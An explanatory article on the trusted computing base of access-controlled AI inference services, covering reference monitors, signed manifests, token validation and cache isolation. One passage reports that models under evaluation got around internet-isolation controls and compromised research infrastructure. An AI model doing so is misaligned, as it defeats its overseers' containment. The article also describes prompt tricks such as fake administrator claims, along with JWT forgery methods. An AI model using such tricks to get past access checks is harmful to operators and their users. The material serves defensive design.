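# The trusted computing base of AI inference systems: identity services, signed model manifests and audit instrumentation

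## What is a trusted computing base, and how does an AI inference server work?

A trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the hardware, software, keys and services whose failure can break a system's stated security guarantee. An AI inference service runs a trained model on users' requests and returns the output. Some services offer everyone the same model with the same capabilities. Others use access-controlled inference, in which the user's authorization determines which capabilities or model parameters a request can use. For example, a vetted laboratory might get help with a kind of biology that the general public does not. The operator, which is the organisation that runs or deploys the service and is responsible for who may use what, guarantees that requests stay within these limits. The TCB is everything that must work for that guarantee to hold.

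### Where the idea comes from

The concept is much older than language models. In October 1967 the Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the US Department of Defense, set up a task force on protecting classified information in computers that many people shared from a distance. A planning study that James P. Anderson led for the US Air Force followed in 1972 and described a reference monitor: an abstract machine that stands between subjects (users' programs) and objects (files, devices, memory) and checks every access. Anderson's study set three requirements for any real mechanism that plays this part. The US Department of Defense (1985) repeated them in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, whose nickname is the Orange Book:

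1. The mechanism must be tamper-proof.
2. Every access must invoke it.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test, with assurance that the analysis and tests are complete.

The first two requirements, that the mechanism be tamper-proof and always active, are obvious. The third, that someone be able to examine all of it, is harder to meet. It matters because a mechanism that meets the first two might still contain a mistake, and nobody can rule that out without a full examination.

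Many commercial systems of the time were too large or too tangled to meet the third requirement. The Department of Defense wanted to evaluate them anyway, so it used "trusted computing base" to mean whatever parts of a system enforced its security, from a small security kernel to the entire computer. The term was already in use. The Orange Book's reference list includes *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base*, a November 1979 report by G. H. Nibaldi of the MITRE Corporation, which predates the 1981 John Rushby paper that one common account credits with the term. The first edition of the criteria appeared in August 1983 and the revision in December 1985. The department cancelled the standard in 2002, by which time the international Common Criteria had replaced it, but its vocabulary remained in use.

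The 1985 glossary defines the TCB as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system". It adds that correct enforcement depends both on those mechanisms and on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. If an administrator enters the wrong clearance, the system can give a user access they shouldn't have, even when its mechanisms work correctly.

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines the TCB as a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, distinguished from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. This definition identifies components by what happens when they fail, whereas the Orange Book identifies them by their job. The failure test suits a modern service better because a component that wasn't designed as a protection mechanism, such as a cache,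 may still be able to break the security guarantee.

Lampson and colleagues then qualified their definition by noting that failures outside the TCB can do some damage. A well-designed system is "fail-secure", meaning that if an untrusted component breaks, the system may wrongly refuse access but will not wrongly grant it.

A "trusted" component is one the system relies on, whether or not anyone has shown it to be reliable, so the label is more a warning than praise. A machine's TCB is always defined relative to a particular guarantee. For example, a web server is outside the TCB of the operating system beneath it, because the operating system is meant to contain misbehaving programs, but it is inside the TCB of a shopping site that promises to keep customers' accounts separate.

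### Two design principles

Designers try to keep the TCB small because everything in it has to work. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic argument for this in 1975, in a list of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, still showed the original page to a computer-security class four decades later. Two of the eight principles matter most for what follows.

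Economy of mechanism is the advice to keep the design as simple and small as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder gave a reason specific to security. Normal use reveals ordinary bugs, but not bugs that allow improper access, because ordinary users never try to gain it. Someone has to find those bugs by inspecting the code line by line, which is practical only when there is little code. For a related reason, the Department of Defense limited systems whose designers had added security afterwards to its lower evaluation classes. The TCB of such a system spreads over most of the system, evaluators can only test it, and no test of something so complex is exhaustive.

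The second principle, fail-safe defaults, requires a system to refuse access unless it finds a positive reason to allow it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates it with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to come in. Saltzer and Schroeder traced the idea to E. Glaser in 1965 and defended it by comparing the effects of mistakes. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to shut out somebody who should have access and who then complains, whereas a mistake in one that lists exclusions tends to let in somebody who may well say nothing. A system that follows the principle is now said to "fail closed", meaning that it denies access whenever authorization is missing, malformed or unverifiable.

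### One request through an inference server

Suppose Ana, whose employer has permission to use a restricted capability, sends a question to a hosted model. Ben, who has an ordinary account, sends another a few milliseconds later.

Both requests first reach a gateway, the program at the edge of the service. It decrypts each request, checks a credential such as an API key (a secret string sent with each request), applies usage limits and passes the text on with some metadata. The server usually places the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) before the user's text. A tokenizer then splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each identified by a number.

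The model is already in memory by then, because the server loaded a checkpoint at start-up. A checkpoint is the set of stored files that hold the model's weights and the configuration needed to load them. The weights are the numbers that training produced, often many billions of them.

Next the server puts Ana's and Ben's requests into a batch, a group of requests that it runs through the model together. Batching is efficient because the processor has to fetch the weights from memory on every run, whether the run serves one user or eight, and the requests in a full batch share that fetch. Ana's and Ben's requests are now two rows in the same computation, so any setting that applies to the whole batch applies to both.

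A forward pass is one run of the model's computation from input tokens to next-token scores. The model turns each token into a vector and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In a typical layer an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector separately. At the end there is a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary, and the server converts the scores into probabilities:

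p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

It selects a token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass. An answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes.

The KV cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens (the "keys" and "values" of the attention step) so that later passes can reuse them instead of computing them again. Some servers also keep these results after a request ends and reuse them for another request that begins with the same text. Saltzer and Schroeder asked designers to be sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an authority check, since the authority may change. A KV cache holds computed results rather than permissions, but reusing it carries a similar risk. If the server built part of a cache with restricted weights on Ana's behalf and then reused it for Ben, his answer would depend on those weights even though they never ran during his request.

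Two further parts of the model matter for access control. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward step consists of several interchangeable sub-networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. If *h* is the token's vector, the layer computes

y = Σ g_e(h) · E_e(h), summed over the selected experts *e*,

where E_e is the expert's computation and g_e the weight that the router gives it. A clear example comes from Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, a study by two independent researchers of access control inside such models. Their main test model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has roughly 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for any one token. In each of the two layers that they modified, the original model has 128 experts. As they note, designers have built routers of this sort for quality, efficiency and an even load on the experts. Authorization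 was not among the aims.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a base model's behaviour when switched on. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Where the base model multiplies a vector *x* by a large matrix *W*, a LoRA adapter adds a second term made from two thin matrices:

Wx + (α/r) · B(Ax)

Here *r*, the rank, sets how thin the matrices are, and α is a scaling constant. Huang and Singh trained an adapter for comparison, with a rank of 70 for most matrices. Each expert matrix in their model is 2,048 by 768, or about 1.57 million weights, and a rank-70 adapter for it has 70 × (2,048 + 768) = 197,120 weights. Switching the adapter off means leaving out the second term.

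Once the server has selected the last token, it turns the tokens back into text, may filter the result, and returns it through the gateway. Ordinarily, the gateway checks Ana's and Ben's keys once, when their requests arrive. Nothing checks whether a given row may use the weights when they run. An operator who wants such a check has to add it to software built for other purposes, which is close to the Orange Book's case of security added afterwards.

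### Identity, hashes and signatures

Any such check depends on who made the request and what that person is allowed to access. Lampson and colleagues called answering the question "Who said this?" authentication. Authorization answers "Who is trusted to access this?" In an inference service, an identity service handles authentication and a policy service handles authorization. If authentication fails, the server identifies Ben as Ana, whereas if authorization fails, it identifies Ben correctly but still gives him Ana's permissions.

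Authentication is also indirect. Lampson and colleagues pointed out that a person never communicates with a program directly, but always through a channel such as a keyboard, a network connection or an encryption key. The server detects only that a message arrived with a certain key. Attributing the message to Ana is an inference, and it is only as reliable as her care of the key.

An operator also needs a way to check that the checkpoint on disk is the one the developer released. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short fixed-length value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value. The most common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The SHA-256 hash that Huang and Singh published for their selected checkpoint begins with b154511b. Anyone with a copy of the file can recompute the hash, and a change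 to a single weight would produce a different value.

A hash alone does not show who vouches for the file, and an intruder who can replace the checkpoint may be able to replace the published hash too. To address this, the signer uses a private key to compute a digital signature over the data. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data.

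A Merkle tree extends the method to many items. For a checkpoint of four files, the signer hashes each file to get h1, h2, h3 and h4, hashes the pairs to get a = H(h1, h2) and b = H(h3, h4), and then computes root = H(a, b). A signature on the root covers all four files. Someone who has only the third file can verify that it belongs to the set with two extra values, h4 and a. They hash the file, hash the result together with h4 to get b, hash a and b together, and compare the result with the signed root. The number of extra values grows very slowly with the number of files, reaching only 20 for a million files.

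Signatures make the TCB smaller. Lampson and colleagues observed that a system can fetch a signed message from an untrusted place without losing any confidence that the signer sent it, so the storage and the network don't need to be in the TCB. The keys and the code that checks the signature still do. A valid signature on a model shows that its bytes are the ones that were signed, but not that the server ran them. Trusted execution environments (hardware-isolated areas whose memory the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or alter) can provide evidence about whether it did.

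### Why a prompt or a refusal is not a reference monitor

The easiest way to restrict Ben would be to write a rule into the system prompt that limits this kind of help to authorized users. Another is to train the model to refuse. Huang and Singh describe both as ways of asking one active model to behave differently. These methods affect what the model is likely to write, but the operator can't learn from them whether the computation used restricted parameters.

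Both methods fail Anderson's requirements most plainly on tampering. The system prompt and Ben's text enter the model as one sequence of tokens, and the attention step mixes information from both. Ben cannot delete the rule, but he can write text that changes its effect, for instance by claiming to be an administrator or by formatting his message to look like new instructions. A prompt lacks what the Orange Book called a "trusted path", a way for a person to communicate with the TCB that untrusted software cannot imitate. A trained refusal has the same weakness, although it is stored in the weights, which Ben cannot edit. Whether the model refuses a particular request depends on the scores that the forward pass produces, and Ben's text is an input to that pass.

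A reference monitor must decide before the access takes place, so a model's refusal does not meet the requirement of being always invoked, even though the model processes every request. When the model begins to write "I can't help with that", the weights that hold the capability may already have run, and the refusal controls only what text comes out. A refusal also fails the requirement of being small enough to analyse, because the mechanism is the entire model. Nobody can inspect 30 billion weights line by line, so the evidence that the model will refuse comes from tests on samples of prompts, and an attacker can look for a prompt outside the sample.

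An operator whose guarantee depends on a trained refusal has put the whole model inside the TCB and lets restricted users write part of the model's input, which limits what the operator can promise. A defender of trained refusals could reply that a good one stops nearly everybody, and that an imperfect barrier is worth having. Huang and Singh agree that behavioural defences remain necessary, not least because a model may be able to do much the same thing with weights that every user can reach.

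## Which parts of an inference system have to be trusted?

A component belongs in the TCB if an attacker who completely controls it could break the stated guarantee while everything else works as designed. A component is outside the TCB if the worst the attacker could cause is a wrongful refusal, a slow answer or an outage.

Which parts have to be trusted depends on the exact wording of the guarantee. Huang and Singh guarantee module non-participation, meaning that the restricted experts do not execute during a request that lacks authorization. Taken literally, this would leave the KV cache outside the TCB, since reusing Ana's cached results for Ben runs no restricted expert during his request. But Huang and Singh count cache separation as trusted, so it makes sense to test the slightly wider guarantee that a request without authorization neither runs the restricted experts nor reuses anything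 they computed.

Experiments can show that a component is inside the TCB, but they are poor evidence that one is outside. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, built a runtime that checks the actions an AI agent tries to take through its tools, then removed the checks one at a time and reran 18 scripted attacks. Six attacks succeeded without the check that the caller holds a matching grant, but none succeeded without the check that determines which resource a call will actually touch. None of the 18 attacks depended on the resource check, but removing it led to an unauthorized read in a separate test that Liu wrote to target it.

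### The components

Huang and Singh list six trusted components: identity and policy services, policy-to-mask compilation (the step that turns a decision into the set of experts open to a request), the routing code, signed manifests, per-request cache separation, and audit instrumentation. In their threat model, the attacker also cannot modify the policy object, the model weights, the inference binary or the host. This assumption amounts to trusting all four, so they belong in the TCB as well. "Host" covers a great deal, so the table divides it into parts.

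| Component | What it is trusted to do | What its compromise gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service | Attribute each request to the right person, organisation or program | The permissions of any user, including Ana |
| Policy service | Decide correctly what that identity may use | A grant for an account that should have none |
| Policy-to-mask compilation | Turn each decision into the set of experts open to that row of the batch | Restricted experts for a row that the policy service refused |
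| Routing code | Exclude the closed experts before selecting any | Restricted experts on any request |
| Signed manifest and the code that verifies it | Identify the approved files and reject all others | Restricted weights loaded under a public expert's name |
| Cache separation | Keep results computed under one authorization away from requests under another | Answers that depend on restricted experts |
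| Audit instrumentation | Record each decision and what ran | Unauthorized use with a clean record |
| Weights in memory | Stay identical to the verified files | Restricted weights copied over public ones after the check |
| Inference binary | Contain the code that people reviewed | Control of the routing, cache and audit code together |
| Operating-system kernel | Isolate programs and protect their memory | Read and write access to everything on the machine |
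| GPU driver | Separate programs' GPU memory and run the computations they submit | Access to weights and caches, or altered computations |
| GPU firmware | Start the device correctly and enforce its isolation | Similar access, at a level the operating system may be unable to inspect |
| Build pipeline | Compile the reviewed source without changing it | A back door in a binary with a valid signature |
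| Deployment configuration | Switch the checks on and point to the right services, keys and checkpoint | A bypass without any change to the code |
| Signing keys | Sign only what their holders approved | Valid signatures on files of the attacker's choice |
| Key holders and administrators | Approve only correct releases and permissions | Whatever their keys and accounts allow |
| Tool authorization layer | Check each action that the model requests outside the server | A route from the model's output to the host or to other systems |

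The manifest is needed because the access checks rely on the experts' labels. Suppose an attacker replaces a public expert with a copy of a restricted one. Ben can then use the restricted capability even though the identity service recognises him, the policy service refuses him access, the mask blocks the experts labelled restricted, and the log correctly records that none of them ran.

Huang and Singh mention a compromised kernel, cache manager or tool authorization layer among the failures that would defeat their guarantee. On an inference server, "kernel" can mean either the core of the operating system or a small program that runs on the GPU, for example to multiply two matrices. Both belong in the TCB. A faulty GPU kernel could compute with the wrong expert's weights even after the routing code had selected the right expert.

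Deployment configuration is easy to overlook because it isn't code. If someone leaves on a debugging setting that disables the mask, the guarantee fails for everyone, even if every program on the server matches its signature. The same is true of a setting that points the server to a test copy of the policy service.

Sources classify audit instrumentation differently. Huang and Singh put it in the TCB. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, give their own system's audit log a separate status, "recording only", because its failure hides an event without causing one. Liu's results fit that view, since removing the audit code let no further attack succeed. However, removing a component is a weaker test than letting an attacker control it. Audit code that runs inside the model server can usually write to the server's memory, so an attacker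 who controls the code could change a mask as well as a log entry. Audit code is therefore inside the TCB for both purposes unless the operator runs it somewhere with read-only access. Even then, it remains in the TCB for any guarantee that includes showing afterwards what happened.

### What can stay outside

The user's prompt can and must stay outside the trusted computing base, because Ben writes it. In Huang and Singh's design, the authorization decision comes from trusted metadata, and no text can change it, including retrieved text. If a retrieved web page contains the sentence "this user is an administrator", that sentence enters the model's input but doesn't change Ben's permissions.

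Liu makes it an explicit rule for agents that a description never grants authority. Two separate implementations of this rule and seven other rules blocked all 18 attacks and completed all 25 legitimate tasks. A weaker setup, with an ownership check, a content scanner and an operator who approved every confirmation prompt, let 11 of the attacks succeed. Liu designed both the attacks and the defences, so the perfect scores mainly show that the rules cover the violations Liu anticipated.

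The routing code has to be trusted, but the learned router doesn't. The router is a set of trained weights that score the experts, and the routing code removes the closed experts before it compares the scores. However, the code has to handle any score the router might produce. In Huang and Singh's formula, the mask adds minus infinity to the score of a closed expert. If a damaged router gave that expert a score of plus infinity, the sum would be undefined and the result would depend on how the sorting function treats undefined values. Replacing the score with minus infinity avoids the problem.

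The operator has to trust that the right weights are in the right places, but not that the model behaves well. Nothing Ben gets the public experts to write will cause a restricted expert to run.

A learned component can stay outside the TCB if a deterministic check runs after it. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati study systems in which a trained classifier decides the requests that written rules leave open. An optional statistical gate then keeps the rate of wrongful grants below a chosen level. Finally, a small program called a shield refuses every request on a fixed deny list and passes all other decisions through unchanged. An attacker who takes over the gate still cannot obtain anything on the list, so the gate is outside the TCB for that guarantee. The shield, the list, the store of user attributes and the path from the shield to the resource are inside it.

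The shield protects only against unsafe requests that are on the list. On a policy that Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati wrote to test this, the classifier granted 27.6% of the unsafe requests that were not on the list, with or without the shield.

People write the deny list by hand, and no other part of the system would catch their mistakes, since even a flawless shield would enforce a wrong list. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati checked such lists against public access policies for every possible request. One of the two researchers had turned 23 explicit restrictions in the policies' descriptions into deny rules, and 16 of these would have refused requests that the policy allows. Three language models, working from the same descriptions, made the same mistake in 63 of 109 rules. In one typical case, a description restricts invoices to the sales department, but a rule elsewhere in the policy lets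 auditors read them. Used without a check, the four lists would have refused between 16% and 78% of the requests that the policies allow.

Such refusals are a nuisance, and an operator who gets enough complaints may switch the check off, but they do not break the security guarantee. A missing rule, or one that matches nothing, does break it, because the request then goes to the untrusted classifier. Twelve of the 113 rules that the models wrote matched no request. One of them restricted registered private recipients, in a system where every private recipient was unregistered.

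Requests with missing attributes were a bigger danger still. The shield missed about 60% of those that belonged on the deny list. An honest classifier then granted about 3% of the deny-list requests, while a hostile one would have granted all the requests the shield missed. This happened because the shield failed open on missing attributes, and one that failed closed would have refused the requests. These percentages also come from the paper's own policy, so they will not carry over to other systems.

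The software that connects each tool to the runtime must also be trusted. Liu calls these connectors adapters, which are unrelated to LoRA adapters. The runtime relies on each connector to report accurately what permission an action needs, what effects it has and which resource it will open. If a connector reports that it will open a shared calendar but opens the payroll instead, every check still passes. In Liu's implementation, the connectors also run in the same process as the runtime, without a sandbox, so a malicious one could alter the runtime's internal state. Liu therefore excludes malicious connectors from the threat model.

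An operator also has to treat a served model with tools as a possible attacker of the host it runs on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models under evaluation in July 2026 got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. Leaving such a model outside the TCB is safe only if the host can withstand whatever the model tries.

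### How reliable is the trusted software?

Much of the table describes code inside the inference engine, the program that loads the weights, forms the batches, manages the cache and runs the forward passes. Engines are large and varied, and a typical one supports dozens of model families. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes their usual parts: start-up code, a model loader, a request parser, a job manager, input and output processing, a manager for memory and the KV cache, a layer that communicates with the hardware, and code that passes messages between servers.

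On 1 December 2024 the public repositories of five popular engines held 2,488 closed reports labelled as bugs, including 1,200 for vLLM. The study sampled 958 of them and found that 929 were genuine bugs with enough detail to analyse. More than 35% of these caused something other than a crash, such as wrong output or an undetected internal error. The count is now old, and most of the bugs probably have no bearing on security. For instance, 136 of them occurred during engine setup, and nearly all of those were simple crashes. Even so, a program with this many parts and faults falls far short of Anderson's third requirement, that people be able to examine the whole mechanism.

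More recently, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested security directly in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*. They built a fuzzer, a program that generates many test inputs to find faults. Theirs varies the timing and overlap of valid requests. They assumed an attacker with an ordinary account who uses only documented features. After eight-hour campaigns on vLLM and on SGLang, another widely used engine, they reported 15 potential vulnerabilities. The developers have confirmed ten, and two have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known security flaws. Of the 13 included in the published breakdown by type, seven involve corrupted state or failed isolation between requests, and the developers have confirmed all seven.

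One of these is a flaw in how an engine keeps different requests' KV caches apart. Zhao and colleagues gave a model mathematics problems with known answers, running each problem alone, alongside an ordinary request and alongside an attacking request, with ten trials of each. The ordinary request did not affect the answers. The attacking request made some answers wrong, though they were still fluent and well formatted, and the server reported no error. Three unrelated attack prompts produced bit-for-bit identical corrupted answers, so the attacker could corrupt the victim's answer but apparently could not choose its content.

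The flaw is a failure of the separation that Huang and Singh's guarantee relies on, and an operator who watched only for crashes and error messages would not have noticed it. However, Zhao and colleagues were not testing access-controlled weights, and they did not show that a user could extract a restricted capability through this flaw.

The fuzzer took about two minutes to find another fault, in SGLang's handling of LoRA adapters. Under a certain mix of valid requests, the scheduler's record of active adapters stopped matching the set the server had loaded. An assertion, a consistency check in the code, then shut down the whole process. Users lose service, but a crash is the better outcome for access control. If the restricted capability is itself an adapter, continuing with a wrong record could mean running it for the wrong person.

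Some of the faults fall outside the guarantee. One client of a vLLM server almost completely blocked eight others by repeating one kind of valid request. Only 16 of the eight clients' requests received a first token in 47 minutes, whereas 3,618 had completed in the period before. Such a blockage would be disastrous for a commercial service, but it would not give Ben access to anything.

Operators usually fix a confirmed flaw by installing the corrected version of the engine when it is released. Until then, they can turn off the affected feature, such as the reuse of cached results between users, and accept slower service. The correction also changes the trusted binary, so the operator has to build, sign and test it again. Huang and Singh advise repeating the tests of cache isolation and mixed-permission batches after any change to the serving software.

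### Making the TCB smaller

Some parts are fairly easy to remove from the trusted computing base. Signatures already keep storage and the network outside it. To avoid trusting a single build machine, the operator can compile the same source on two independent machines and compare the hashes of the results. An attacker then has to compromise both machines or a compiler they share. This method requires engineering work to make builds exactly repeatable. Requiring two people to approve each signature prevents one careless or dishonest key holder from releasing a bad checkpoint alone, but it also slows down urgent repairs.

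An operator can also divide the server into separate processes. The code that handles Ben's raw input, such as the tokenizer, does not need to share memory with the routing code. If they share a process, a memory error in the tokenizer could overwrite a mask. But if one tokenizer serves everybody, an attacker who controlled it could still insert Ben's question into Ana's row of the batch and, if the same process turns tokens back into text, send Ben the answer. To move the tokenizer out of the TCB, the operator needs a separate one for each level of authorization. The extra processes use memory, and moving data between them takes time.

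Added checks need not slow a system much. In Liu's agent runtime, permission checks increased the median time to copy a file by 0.26 milliseconds in one series of measurements and 0.31 in another. By comparison, a single request to a GPT model took a median of 4.6 seconds in a different experiment of Liu's. Isolating the components of an inference engine could add considerably more overhead than checking permissions.

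Another modest step is to share cached results only among users with the same authorization level. This makes mistakes less likely, but the cache manager stays inside the TCB because it keeps the levels apart. The server also has to process a common system prompt once for each level instead of once for everybody.

The most thorough option is to run two servers and keep the restricted weights off the one Ben uses. If his server cannot reach the other one, its mask compilation, routing code and cache separation are no longer part of the TCB, because even a complete takeover of its inference engine would not give him the restricted weights. The gateway that sends each request to the right server and the process that installs the right checkpoint on each machine remain in the TCB.

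Huang and Singh's restricted experts have 151,060,480 weights, which take up about 0.3 gigabytes at two bytes each. A second copy of the 30-billion-weight base model needs about 60 gigabytes. Separate copies are also less efficient to run, because Ana's and Ben's requests can no longer share a batch. If a service has many levels of authorization, keeping a full copy for each would quickly become impractical.

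Hardware isolation can take the host's operating system and administrators out of the TCB, but it requires trusting the chip's maker. The identity and policy services always stay in the TCB, because a system that gives Ana and Ben different capabilities has to establish which of them is asking.

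## How does the system establish who is asking and what they may use?

Ana's question arrives at the gateway with a credential attached. Before the model runs, the service must decide from that credential whether the request may use the restricted capability. An error at any step can give Ana's access to Ben.

### From credential to decision

The simplest credential is an API key, which the gateway looks up to find the matching account. Anyone who holds the key can use it, and it keeps working until someone replaces it. Ana's software sends the key with every request, so it has many chances to end up in a log file.

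A more careful design uses the long-lived credential as rarely as possible. Ana logs in to the identity service, or her software presents its key, and the service returns a signed token, a short message that identifies her and soon expires. Her software sends the token with each request. Many services issue tokens through OAuth, a widely used framework for giving a program limited access to an account. A common format is the JSON Web Token, whose fields can include the issuer, the subject (here Ana's account), the audience (the service the token is for) and the expiry time.

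A valid signature is not enough. Sheffer, Hardt and Jones (2020), in *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices*, describe attacks on services that skipped other checks. A server that receives Ana's token should do the following:

1. Verify the signature with an algorithm that the server chose in advance. The token's header names an algorithm, but an attacker can edit the header. When it said "none", some software libraries accepted the token without checking any signature. Others could be tricked into using the issuer's public key as a shared secret, so anyone who had the public key could forge a token.
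2. Confirm that the signing key belongs to the named issuer. Otherwise a customer's identity service could sign tokens in the operator's name.
3. Confirm that the subject is a valid account with that issuer.
4. Confirm that the audience is the inference service. If the server ignores this field, an attacker who takes over the operator's billing dashboard can use the tokens that Ana sent there to query the model.
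5. Confirm that the token is of the right type, since one issuer may sign several kinds for different purposes.
6. Confirm that the token has not expired.
7. Confirm that the sender holds the private key to which the identity service tied the token.

This last check is called proof of possession, and it protects Ana if someone copies her token. *RFC 9449* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) defines one method, DPoP, for OAuth. Ana's software creates a pair of keys, and the identity service puts a fingerprint of the public key in her token. With each request, the software signs a small message that contains the request's address, the time and a unique number. The server verifies the signature, compares the public key with the fingerprint and can reject a number it has seen before. Someone who finds the token in a log can't sign new requests with it because they don't have the private key.

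The IETF, the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards, recommended both proof of possession and audience checks in its January 2025 guidance on OAuth. Neither helps if the thief has taken over Ana's computer and can use her private key. If the key is in a hardware module that prevents copying, the thief can use it only while they have access to the module.

Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues (2026) have already drafted an update to the guidance after researchers found new classes of attack. In one, a malicious server tricks a program into signing a credential whose audience is a different, honest server.

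A valid token identifies the account that sent the request, and the policy service determines what that account may use. It might check Ana's role, her employer's contract and whether her vetting is up to date. It could then return a short record stating that this account may use restricted biology for this request, under policy version 12, for the next 30 seconds. The gateway attaches the record to the request as metadata, outside the prompt, and the model server uses it to determine which parameters can run.

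The policy service decides whether to allow a request, and the model server enforces that decision. This separation lets an administrator change who has access without modifying the inference engine, and it keeps the rules in one place where reviewers can read them. However, some requests might reach the model server without going through the policy service, for instance from an old endpoint for overnight batch jobs. The model server should therefore refuse any request that arrives without a decision.

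It also has to read the decision strictly. Huang and Singh's code grants access only if the trusted metadata contains a field named allow_private whose value is the Boolean *true*. It refuses the text string "true", a misspelled field name, or a value nested inside another field. Strictness matters because many programming languages treat any non-empty string as true, even "false". In their stress test, the code interpreted all 152 authorization events as intended, granting 56 and refusing 96. The test covered malformed decisions and users who claimed privileges in their prompts, but not a thief who logs in with Ana's password and receives a well-formed decision.

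### How services identify each other

The model server usually doesn't receive Ana's login. It receives a message over the internal network that identifies the request as Ana's and lists the restricted capability as one she may use. If the server accepts this message from any internal caller, an attacker who takes over a minor program on the same network, such as one that collects performance statistics, can send the same message with Ben's name in it.

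The IETF guidance describes a version of this problem that doesn't require access to the internal network. Gateways often pass information to the servers behind them in HTTP headers, named fields at the top of a request. If the gateway also forwards headers from outside, Ben can add the authorization header himself. The gateway therefore has to remove or overwrite any security-related header a user sends. The servers behind it have to authenticate the gateway, and the connection between them has to prevent others from reading, inserting or replaying messages.

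Mutual TLS is the usual way to secure that connection. In ordinary TLS, which protects most websites, only the server proves its identity, by presenting a certificate and showing that it holds the matching private key. In mutual TLS, the caller does the same. The model server can then accept authorization metadata only from a caller whose certificate identifies it as the gateway. It can reject such metadata from the statistics program, even though that program also has a valid certificate.

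Each program needs its own identity. SPIFFE, an open standard, gives each workload (a program that operators deploy for one purpose) a name within a trust domain, such as a company's production environment. An authority in that domain signs a certificate or token that contains the name. SPIFFE recommends certificates where possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can replay it. Tokens are still necessary in some systems where a proxy between two programs ends one encrypted connection and starts another.

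A workload needs to prove its identity before it has any credentials. Under SPIFFE, it calls a service on its own machine, which identifies the calling process and returns a short-lived key and certificate. This avoids having an administrator give the workload a password, which would be another long-lived secret to protect. CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, which covers both the SPIFFE standard and SPIRE, software that implements it, explains that the verification covers the machine and how the process came to run on it.

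SPIFFE relies on the host to isolate workloads so that one can't steal credentials issued to another. The operating-system kernel is therefore part of the TCB for workload identity too. A certificate also doesn't show whether the gateway is behaving correctly. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity systems for AI agents, points out that workload identity shows that a trusted process is communicating but doesn't guarantee what it will do next.

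### Keys that work for only one role

The operator can limit the harm from a compromised gateway by restricting what each key may sign. The identity service's key would be valid only for statements about who Ana is, the policy service's key for decisions about what she may use, and the gateway's key for forwarding requests. An attacker who stole the gateway's key could not produce a decision that gives Ben access. They might still attach Ana's decision to Ben's request, so each decision needs to name the account and the request it covers.

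*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a prototype system for authorizing AI agents that use tools. Its verifier checks that a signature is valid, that the signing key is allowed to perform that role, and that the message is a permitted change from the one before it. Every task starts with a root grant, a signed statement of the most that the task may do. Later components can narrow this authority, but widening it requires a separate grant.

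A key for one stage cannot issue a root grant. Zheng and Yang tightened this rule after an earlier version of their prototype let a component sign its own starting message and then the rest of the chain. The starting message could claim very broad authority, and every later check would pass because the authority never increased after that.

However, an attacker who obtains a key that the system accepts for root grants can issue a broad grant despite the restrictions on the other keys, and every component will correctly verify it and everything derived from it. In an inference service, stealing the policy service's signing key would have much the same effect. Operators commonly keep such keys in hardware modules that sign without revealing the key. If a root key signs only occasionally, they can also require a second person to approve each signature. They can't do this for a policy service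 that signs a decision every few milliseconds, so its key is harder to protect.

Zheng and Yang tested their design against 2,560 simulated attacks, which covered 32 kinds of fault in four settings with 20 variations of each combination. None caused a harmful action. When a gateway checked the policy but the system trusted every later component, 96.9% of the attacks succeeded. With an added final check that the action matched its permit, 65.6% still succeeded, because a component between the gateway and the final check could change the action before the permit was issued. Removing the check on roles from the full design made the system vulnerable in four of the 128 combinations of fault and setting, and removing the authentication of root grants did so in 16.

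These results are good evidence that checking a decision only at the gateway is too weak. They don't show how often real attacks would succeed, because Zheng and Yang, who run a security company, wrote the faults themselves, and the 20 variations differ only in details such as names and amounts. The checks were quick, with a full sequence of signing, verification and simulated action taking a median of 7.17 milliseconds, excluding network delays.

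### How quickly can the operator withdraw access?

Suppose Ana receives a 60-minute token at 10:00, and her employer reports it stolen at 10:05. The identity service marks the token as revoked, but a server that checks only the signature and expiry time won't detect the revocation, so the token can keep working for another 55 minutes. If tokens last five minutes, a revoked token can keep working for at most five minutes, provided that the identity service refuses to renew it.

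Removing nearly all of the delay requires checking every request with a central service, which greatly increases that service's load. With 10,000 active clients, 60-minute tokens require about three renewals a second and five-minute tokens about 33. If each client sends a request every two seconds, checking every request requires 5,000 lookups a second.

Central checks also make outages worse. If the identity service fails for 30 minutes and tokens expire at evenly spread times, about half the clients with 60-minute tokens lose access by the end. With five-minute tokens, all clients lose access within five minutes, and with a check on every request, they lose it immediately. The operator could let the system fail open, accepting requests during the outage, but that would give an attacker with a revoked token a reason to cause an outage.

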